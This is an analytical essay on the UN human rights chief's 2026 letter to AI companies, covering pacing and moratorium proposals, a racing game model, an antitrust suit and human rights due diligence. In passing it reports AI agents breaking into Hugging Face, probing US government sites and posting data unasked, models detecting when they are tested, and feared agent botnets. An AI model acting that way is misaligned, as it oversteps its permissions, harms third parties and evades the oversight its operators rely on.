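*Existential risk narratives about artificial intelligence do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Immediate harms remained their greater concern throughout. The experiments are good evidence of what the public thinks after reading a headline, but they didn't measure how a parliament with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget divides its attention.

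Türk tries to avoid the choice in his letter, and others have done the same. The Elders, a group of former leaders, published a declaration that AI safety "must be broadened" to cover social, political and economic effects. Mary Robinson, a former High Commissioner, and Bengio both signed it. Two days after Türk's letter, consumer and civic groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause joined AI safety organisations in a letter to the US Senate, published by ARI (2026), a campaign group for AI regulation. The signatories called the risks from the most advanced AI "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" and wanted independent audits, binding standards and further protections for children who use chatbots.

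This alliance answers part of the objection. Independent testing and incident reports could reveal a chatbot that encourages suicide as well as an agent that escapes from its test environment. Like Gebru and her colleagues, Türk places responsibility on the companies and the governments that should control them. He also does not treat people at a welfare office as a minor concern compared with existential risk.

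The alliance does less for the problem of attention. The UN News report put "existential risks" in its headline and mentioned disinformation near the end. A minister who read only the headline would not learn that Türk was also worried about access to public services. The alliance doesn't answer at all Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the forecasts are unreliable and some of the remedies harmful, which applies whatever else the letter discusses.

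Joining the two subjects could also confuse readers. The phrase "existential risks to every aspect of our lives" covers both the claim that AI is eroding privacy and the claim that it will kill everyone, but there is strong evidence only for the first. Readers could easily take the evidence about privacy as support for the claim about extinction, or dismiss the privacy concerns because they reject that claim.

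### Precaution and the cost of waiting

Türk's call to act before it is too late resembles the precautionary principle in environmental law. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

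Under this fairly modest version, uncertainty alone is a poor excuse for doing nothing, but governments don't have to ban everything that might be dangerous. A stronger version requires producers to prove that a product is safe before they sell it. Türk has leaned towards the stronger version when comparing AI with medicine. In opening remarks at a UN session on AI, according to a UN transcript, he said that a new drug may go through 10 to 15 years of trials and review, that many drugs fail, and that mistakes still happen. He then asked whether AI was getting the same care.

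The comparison with drug trials helps in deciding who should bear the burden of proof, but not in deciding how long testing should take. A drug remains the same molecule throughout its trial, whereas a developer would change an AI model many times over ten years, and the version that entered the trial in 2026 would be obsolete by the end. Drug trials also test for known kinds of harm in patients whom doctors can observe, while some AI models can detect when they are being tested.

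The main objection to the precautionary principle is that delay can also cause harm. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. For example, a government that delays a new medicine to avoid side effects exposes patients to the disease, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both approving the medicine and refusing it. Sunstein accepts a narrower form of precaution for potential catastrophes, provided that governments also weigh the downsides of the precautions.

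Delaying the use of AI while regulators deliberate would also cause some irreversible harm, such as blindness that could have been prevented. The panel describes an AI system that has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands of them from going blind.

But that example is not a good argument against slowing frontier AI. The screening tool is built for one job, and the panel finds that such tools have produced the best-proven gains in health, education, science and agriculture and are easier to govern. A government could place strict conditions on the most powerful general-purpose models without affecting the eye clinics.

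Cybersecurity is a more serious case because the benefits do come from frontier models. According to the panel, Mozilla used to fix about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox, but with the help of advanced models it fixed 423 in April 2026. A model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. Delaying such models would leave these flaws open to anyone who found them by other means, while releasing the models to everyone would help attackers find the flaws first. Anthropic's restricted release was a compromise, and it suggests that the useful question is often who gets access and on what conditions.

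The Rio version suits the evidence better than the drug trial does. Rules requiring frontier companies to report serious incidents and let competent outsiders test their models would cost little compared with what those companies spend, and a government could repeal either rule if the danger turned out to be small. Both make sense even if Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high. A long halt in frontier development would need a much stronger case, because it would delay real benefits and might achieve little if rivals carried on.

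## Limiting the pace of AI development

A long halt is only one way to slow AI down. Companies do at least four things that they, or a government, could slow separately:

- **Training.** A company can start training its next model later, or train a smaller one.
- **Internal use.** A company's own staff get a new model before anyone else, and they use it to help build the next one. The company could keep the model away from that work for a while.
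- **Public release.** A company can finish a model and not sell it, or offer it only to a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. This limits misuse by outsiders, but the company's research can continue at full speed.
- **Growth in computing power.** Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a government could cap how much computing power companies use for AI research. Without a cap, a company that delays training can keep buying chips and make up some of the lost time with a larger training run.

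Outsiders mostly see AI companies' releases. If a company stopped releasing its models but kept using them to build better ones, the public would think AI development had slowed down when it hadn't.

Pacing means slowing training, internal use or release so that safeguards can catch up. A pause is a complete stop, either for a set time or until a company has fixed some problem. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A moratorium is a stop that an authority imposes on everyone, usually until certain conditions hold. Headlines tend to call all three a "slowdown", which makes their supporters seem to agree more than they do.

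### The staff letter of July 2026

Pacing had support inside the companies before Türk wrote to them. In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 July, according to Hsiao's *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms* (2026). An August opinion piece in Deseret News gave the number as 1,376, and the total later reached 1,386.

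The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI would then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace it.

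The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development later and did not call for a slowdown now. The Deseret News article wrongly summarises their request as slowing development until people can be sure of controlling the models. Someone could sign the statement and still believe that companies should continue at full speed for another year, provided governments spent that year working out how to check each other's training runs.

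Amodei signed, as did Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

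At least a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, which Deseret News takes as a sign that the message was unwelcome. Some employers may not have welcomed it, but it would be odd for employees to fear punishment for signing the same statement as their chief scientist. Some signatories may just have wanted to avoid attention online.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the staff letter by saying that companies must actually slow down. He defined pacing carefully. Companies would go on training models and making technical progress, but would take enough time to make the models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

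1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help for legal reasons.
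3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its competitors. The other two steps depend on other people.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar motives but greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for this, but the break-in makes his fear hard to dismiss.

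He also explained that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those problems. By 2026, they could study models that did such things. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

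OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk (whose AI company is called xAI in some reports and SpaceXAI in others) all publicly agreed with him that day, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Such agreement was unusual among four fierce competitors. But the report mentions no promise by any of the other three to delay a particular model, and a company gives up little by supporting a slowdown that begins only when everyone else joins in.

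### The call for a moratorium

On 29 September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts demanded much more by calling for a global moratorium (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement. The groups work on subjects including digital rights, labour, racial justice and the environment.

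They want governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier AI immediately and to start negotiating a binding international agreement. Companies should stop developing, deploying and selling such models, and investors should stop paying for them. The moratorium would end only after five conditions hold:

- Independent assessors check advanced models against internationally agreed standards before release, and certify that the developer can contain them and shut them down.
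- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, failed tests and what they did about them.
- Companies carry out human rights and environmental due diligence, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun people's ability to contain it.
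- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The groups define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm. A ban based on this definition would be difficult to enforce, because a regulator would first have to decide which existing models qualify. Taken literally, the ban on deployment and sale could take products away from people who already depend on them. Because the standards must be agreed internationally, a single important government could also prolong the moratorium by refusing to agree. The signatories may accept that, since they think a long delay is safer than the current race, but their proposal is closer to an indefinite ban than to a short pause.

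Like the groups' statement, Türk's letter asked for independent testing, incident reports and mandatory due diligence. He wrote that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept, and the groups similarly wrote that a few companies must not determine "what level of danger the public should accept". Unlike the groups, he did not call for AI development to wait until those safeguards existed, according to reports of the letter.

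Türk's position on pace is closer to that of Amodei, whose essay he welcomed. Türk asked for incident reports and test results, which a government could use to order a delay, but they would not slow anyone down much by themselves.

| Proposal | What would slow down | Who would make it happen | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | Nothing yet; it concerns tools for slowing automated AI development later | The US government, working with others | No slowdown to end |
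| Amodei, 12 September | Improvements in frontier models' capabilities | Companies together, with government help and outside evaluators | No date; safeguards must have time to keep up |
| Türk, 14 September | Not specified in reports; he welcomed Amodei's proposal | Host States, through binding rules on companies | Not specified in reports |
| Civil society groups, 29 September | All development, deployment, sale and financing of frontier AI | Governments | After all five conditions hold |

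### Why companies race when they would rather not

A simple game shows why four leading companies don't just slow down, even if their heads want to. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each result is for each company, counting profit, influence and safety together.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
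| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A law could change the result by imposing a penalty *F* on any company that races. If B paces, A gets 4 − *F* by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 − *F* by racing and 1 by pacing. In both cases, pacing is better for A if *F* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, both companies would pace and get 3 each, and neither would pay the penalty. This gives a company a good reason to ask for regulation that applies to itself.

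The law works much less well if it can't reach B, perhaps because B is in another country. B still does better by racing, while A faces the penalty and does better by pacing. A's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and B's rises from 2 to 4, the best result in the table. The government has hurt its own company and helped the foreign one, which is still racing. Türk is trying to avoid this outcome when he asks the United States and China to align their rules.

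#### Repeating the game

Real companies make this choice again with every model, which gives them another way to cooperate. Suppose each company limits its pace as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. A company that races first gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, or *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the gain when *d* is at least one half. So two companies that care enough about the future can keep limiting their pace without any law.

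The agreement depends on each company finding out when the other has raced, which is difficult if a rival can train or use a model in secret. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help detect this. The agreement also depends on the companies expecting later rounds in which racing can be punished. A company that thinks self-improving AI could give the winner a permanent lead has little reason to fear that punishment, so the agreement is most likely to break down when the danger is greatest.

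#### What the game leaves out

The most important omission is the harm to people outside the two companies. A and B choose according to their own results, but a disaster would also hurt people who own no shares in either company. Racing would not be acceptable just because both companies were happy to do it.

The game also treats pacing as all or nothing, although a company can slow down by six weeks or by two years. It has only two players, and agreements get harder with more players. It assumes that both companies know the numbers.

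The numbers could easily be different. A company's leaders might value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4 if they believed it carried a serious risk of killing them too. Pacing would then be the better choice if the other company paced, although racing would still be better if the other raced. Each company would mostly need reassurance that the other would pace, and public statements like those of 12 September could be very useful.

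Safety can also be good for business. In his November essay, Amodei argued that a careful company attracts staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, a reward of more than 1 for pacing has the same effect as a penalty of more than 1 for racing. But his evidence comes from his own recruiting, and a rival gives up much less by copying a popular safety practice than by delaying a model.

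### The antitrust suit

The companies' agreement also created a legal problem, because US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the others endorsed it. They also cite the July staff statement as an early sign of coordination. They argue that an agreement to make AI progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" gives subscribers less for their money.

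They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies controlled its safety. His view that these companies should not be in charge is similar to Türk's.

The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement, because companies can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. The plaintiffs also have to show that the agreement harmed subscribers. ABC News reported in November that Anthropic's development had become faster, which does little to suggest that customers were getting a slower product.

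Even a weak case can discourage companies from talking to each other, and Amodei had expected this problem. In his September essay he asked the US government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting the work. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably share a method for testing models without much legal risk, but an agreement on when each can train its next model looks much more like the cartels that antitrust law exists to prevent.

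Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opposed any exemption. He told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give one to the most powerful companies in history, because they could use it to stifle competition. His fear is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could also end up discussing prices or how to keep out a new competitor.

Türk's preference for binding rules avoids much of this problem, because companies do not need to agree among themselves when a government sets the same limit for all of them. His request for sector-wide safety standards is more exposed to it if competitors have to write those standards together without government involvement.

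### What the companies have slowed since the letter

OpenAI was the next company to halt some of its work. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly during the summer while searching US government websites. In one case they found access keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. In another they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

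It was the company's second halt in three months. The first followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. OpenAI paused both times without a law requiring it, but each pause came after something had gone wrong, and the company alone decided when the safeguards were good enough.

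President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, the day of the moratorium call, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

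Anthropic announced its own measures in Amodei's second essay, on 30 November:

- **Training.** It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- **Public release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- **Internal use.** As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

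Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related projects from teams that make its models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers can still use its existing models. None of the three measures limits how much computing power the company buys.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The lack of a prompting incident distinguishes the delay from OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic also slowed down without a promise from anyone else, which the two-company game predicts no company will do. Either Anthropic values caution more than the game assumes, or the delay is less of a disadvantage than it seems.

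Some readers suspected that the pause required little sacrifice. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one group of models and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle this sort of question. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some, but their findings will help the public only if the evaluators are allowed to publish them.

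No company is known to have replied to Türk's letter, though some may have done so privately. Global Issues and AFP both report that rival chiefs supported Amodei, and neither mentions a reply to Türk, but both reports came out on the day he sent the letter. The later reports on the slowdown by Huamani, Condon and Lotz do not mention him. Anthropic has done some things he would probably welcome, but there is no evidence that it did them because he asked.

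### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous AI. Its model gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

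By this estimate, about 95 per cent of the six-week delay disappears. The main reason is probably that Anthropic is continuing its research, so its staff can find better training methods during the six weeks and use them in the January run. Amodei and the forecasters are also measuring different things. Six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead over another but hardly affect when somebody builds a dangerous system.

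The waiting period may matter more. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency make it much longer. The purpose is to slow the process in which each model speeds up work on the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor to keep it under control.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's.

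| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
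| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A 60-day wait can delay AI development by more than 60 days because it applies to each new generation of models. But the total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Lifland describes the uncertainty in these figures as high, and both sets come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. His estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic has promised its 14 days only as an experiment and for models that advance the frontier. Still, the estimates would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and even his proposed legal minimum would add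 about four months.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50, and he thinks the driver should stop the car.

Lifland would also pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than America's lead. For the time being, he would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than have officials decide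 whether each model is safe enough. Regulators can count chips, but experts still disagree about how to assess a model's risk.

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If it takes one or two years of careful work, as he suggests, a moderate slowdown among American companies might provide most of that time. If it takes ten years, a slowdown that leaves out China cannot work.

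### The case against slowing down

The simplest objection is that people will die waiting for treatments that AI could have helped find. Amodei makes this point himself. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a slowdown of several years would be terrible for many families, and anyone who proposes one should admit that.

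The objection is much weaker against what Anthropic has done. A measure that delays dangerous capabilities by three days probably does not delay cures by much more. In general, the more a slowdown protects people from powerful AI, the longer it delays the benefits, unless governments can restrict dangerous uses without restricting beneficial ones. The waiting period is a reasonable attempt to do this, because it restricts using new models to build more capable AI but leaves biologists free to use them.

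Another objection is that less careful rivals will catch up. Amodei says America's lead over Chinese models is usually 6 to 12 months, and Trump rejected a slowdown because he wants to keep that lead. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it, if the company loses the full six weeks. But a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the finished model, and Anthropic is using the delay partly to protect its weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That argument is persuasive for delays of weeks or a few months, but it does not justify the many years Lifland has in mind, which is why he wants a deal with China.

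Mowshowitz is less convinced by Anthropic's reasons for staying ahead. Amodei says that a company can influence its competitors' safety practices more easily when it leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that this encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and he considers even the best current safety practices far from adequate.

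The last objection is that the leading companies have an obvious interest in rules that keep competitors from overtaking them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and was about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, though he also calls the race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

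How much pacing would protect the leading companies depends on how governments design it. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up, because they could keep working at full speed until they reached it. Requiring expensive tests and licences from every developer would help the leaders, since Google can afford them more easily than a start-up can. An agreement written by the four companies that were leading in September would probably favour them, whatever their motives. This objection therefore counts much more against a private agreement than against Türk's preference for rules that governments write and enforce.

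## What human rights law asks of companies and States

Türk wanted governments to write the rules for frontier AI partly because human rights treaties bind only the States that ratify them. The treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on companies, according to *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), an official guide for businesses. If an AI company harms someone, the consequences depend mostly on national law. Türk told a UN meeting on AI earlier in 2026 that international human rights law "constitutes a binding legal framework", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*). That is true for governments, but the law generally does not directly bind companies such as OpenAI, which cannot ratify treaties.

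### What treaties require of States

A State that ratifies a human rights treaty must respect, protect and fulfil the rights in it. Respecting a right means not violating it, so the police may not use facial recognition on a whole city without good reason. Protecting it means stopping others, including companies, from violating it. Fulfilling it means taking steps to provide it, such as paying for clinics. Türk's requests to host States rest mainly on the duty to protect.

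A State is not automatically responsible for everything a company does. According to the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), it breaches this duty if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse. The United States did not break human rights law just because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, but a government that did nothing afterwards would have a weaker defence if it happened again.

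States can generally choose how to protect people from AI. Incident reporting, outside testing and mandatory due diligence are sensible measures, but no treaty lists them, so a government could reject all three and argue that it protects people by other means.

The two main host States have also accepted different duties. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers life, privacy and security of person, but has only signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers food and health. China has ratified the second and only signed the first. Türk named all five of these rights as being under threat, but neither Covenant binds both countries. Both have ratified the convention against racial discrimination, which would apply to a benefits system that treated an ethnic minority worse.

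Türk's claim that host States have "a particular obligation" to control their AI companies is strongest for people who live in those States. A Brazilian harmed by an American AI agent is in a weaker legal position. Under the Guiding Principles, international law generally neither requires States to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids them from doing so, though some UN treaty bodies recommend such regulation. However, most of what Türk wants regulated, such as testing a model before release, happens inside the host State.

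### The legal force of an open letter

Türk's letter creates no legal duties, and no court can enforce it. Any legal duty he mentions comes from treaties and national laws that already existed when he wrote.

A letter like this is most useful to people who are already drafting a law. In 2023, Türk sent an open letter to the European Union's institutions while they were negotiating the AI Act. He offered to help finish the text and attached his office's recommendations, which the negotiators could have copied into it. The reports of the 2026 letter mention no draft law that its readers could amend.

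The letter may also later serve as evidence, because a State's responsibility can depend on whether it knew, or should have known, about a danger. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital network in 2028, a government that received Türk's letter will find it harder to claim it had no warning.

### What the Guiding Principles expect of companies

For companies, the main standard is the Guiding Principles. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor working for the UN Secretary-General, spent six years developing the 31 principles, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011, according to Shift, an organisation that helps companies apply them. They apply to every company, whatever its size or location, but they are not a treaty and create no new obligations in international law.

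National law has started to give this standard some force. According to UN News (2025), Türk said in November 2025 that courts in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently found that companies could be accountable for human rights abuses linked to their operations, supply chains or environmental practices. He is asking host States to do the same for AI by passing laws that make human rights due diligence mandatory.

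The process has four steps, and a company that finds it has done harm owes a fifth:

1. **Assess impacts.** The company works out whose rights its product has harmed or could harm, and asks those people.
2. **Act on the findings.** If the company is causing harm, it stops. If a customer or supplier is causing it, the company uses its leverage, meaning its power to change the other party's behaviour.
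3. **Track results.** The company measures whether its actions worked, using complaints as well as its own figures.
4. **Communicate.** It tells the public and the people affected what it found and did.
5. **Provide remedy.** It puts the harm right as far as possible, by apologising, restoring what people lost or compensating them.

The assessment covers risks to people, whereas a company's lawyers usually look for risks to the company, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. If a biased chatbot harms thousands of poor applicants who never find out and never sue, the lawyers might reasonably call the risk small, but it is serious under the Guiding Principles.

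### Which harms come first

A large company will find more problems than it can fix at once. If it has to choose, it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and whether anyone can restore those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they had before. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can restore them in this way, so it can remedy the theft of a laptop but not the leak of a medical history.

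Ordinary risk assessment multiplies severity by probability. In human rights due diligence, severity matters more, and probability mainly helps to decide the order of work in some cases. Suppose a company can fix only one of two faults this month. The first has a 20 per cent chance of killing one person, and the second has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 50. The expected deaths are 0.2 and 0.05, so a company using ordinary risk assessment would fix the first fault, but one that ranked by severity would probably start with the second.

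A company usually doesn't know the probabilities when a technology is new, and its staff have a reason to guess low, since a low guess lets them release the product. Giving severity more weight makes it harder for them to dismiss a disaster as unlikely, though it looks wasteful if the company does know the probabilities.

The rule also grounds Türk's concern with irreversible change in a standard that the Human Rights Council had endorsed 15 years earlier. It supports acting early on face databases and leaked health records, because later action may be useless, and even greater caution about an AI system that nobody could switch off. But the rule concerns harm to people's rights, and some of the changes that worried Türk are hard to describe that way. If a country slowly comes to depend on three AI companies, for example, it may be impossible to identify anyone whose rights they have violated.

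### An agent that can operate other organisations' computers

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that can log in to other organisations' computers and operate them. A hospital might use it to install updates and repair its booking system. The company starts by listing what could go wrong. The entries below are invented.

| Possible harm | How grave | How many people | Can anyone put it right? |
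|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mixes up a day's appointments | Slight for most | Hundreds | Yes, staff can rebook them |
| The agent locks doctors out of patient records | Patients could die | Thousands | Staff can restore the records, but not lives |
| The agent publishes patient records online | Serious | Tens of thousands | No |
| The agent spreads to computers everywhere and nobody can stop it | Possibly catastrophic | Millions or more | Perhaps not |

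The company should ask hospitals and patient groups about these harms before release. It also has to consider people who will never be its customers, since Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI's agents in. After July 2026, no frontier company could credibly call such a break-in unforeseeable.

The company can address the first three harms fairly easily. It can limit the agent to the systems it needs, keep it away from patient records by default, and require a hospital employee to approve any change the hospital could not undo. It should deal with locked and leaked records before mixed-up appointments, even if the mix-ups are far more common. If the company can't reliably stop the agent from publishing records, it should not give the agent access to them.

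In his speech to the UN meeting, Türk also said that human oversight must not be "just a rubber stamp". He wanted an identified person to have the authority, competence, time and independence to alter or stop a system. A technician who approves 400 requests an hour, for example, would not have enough time to meet that standard.

The company's responsibility is less clear when a customer misuses the agent. If a criminal uses it to break into a bank, the company did not choose the crime, but it may have contributed by selling the agent without adequate checks. It should fix those checks and use its leverage over the customer, for example by closing the account, although that would not stop someone who has downloaded the model's files.

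Tracking matters here because OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack for about a week. The company should measure how often the agent tries to exceed its permissions and how quickly staff notice. If staff take days to notice, the company has learned that its safeguards don't work, even if nobody was hurt.

The company should tell an affected hospital at once. Deciding what to tell the public is harder, because a full description of the fault could help attackers. The Guiding Principles recognise safety and commercial confidentiality as considerations when States decide what companies must disclose. A reasonable compromise is to publish news of the incident and its effects quickly, but withhold the technical details until engineers have fixed the fault.

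To remedy the harm, the company can restore the hospital's systems and pay for the damage. It also needs to give patients a way to complain, even though they have no contract with the company and may not know that an agent was involved. Compensating a family cannot undo a patient's death, so most of the protection has to come before release.

#### The unlikely catastrophe

The method is unclear for the last row of the table. An agent that spreads out of control would be the most severe harm, so it should receive attention first. But the Guiding Principles do not set a probability of harm that a company may accept. Whether engineers estimate the chance at one in a million or one in a thousand, two companies could follow every step conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about releasing the agent.

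Due diligence is what a reasonable and prudent company would do in the circumstances. In an established industry, a judge can look at what careful companies normally do. Frontier AI companies have little experience of this danger, and if they are all racing each other, their normal practice may not be prudent.

The method also has difficulty accounting for benefits. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's good works do not make up for its failure to respect rights elsewhere. That rule makes sense for a mining company that builds a school and poisons a river. It is harder to apply to the hospital agent, which might also find security holes through which criminals would have stolen the same patients' records. Releasing the agent and withholding it would then both put the patients' privacy at risk, and the method doesn't settle how to compare the two risks.

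A safety framework could fill part of this gap because its thresholds make it clearer to staff when they should act, though due diligence covers a wider range of harms and people. Türk asked for agreed safety standards as part of due diligence, which suggests that he saw the need for both, but somebody would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk.

### The duties of States across AI's life cycle

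On 18 June 2026, three months before his letter, Türk submitted an OHCHR report on States' obligations from the design of an AI system to its use. He submitted it under *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (UN Human Rights Council, 2025), a resolution the Council had adopted without a vote. The report's main argument is that due diligence is already a legal duty of States, as well as something that companies should do.

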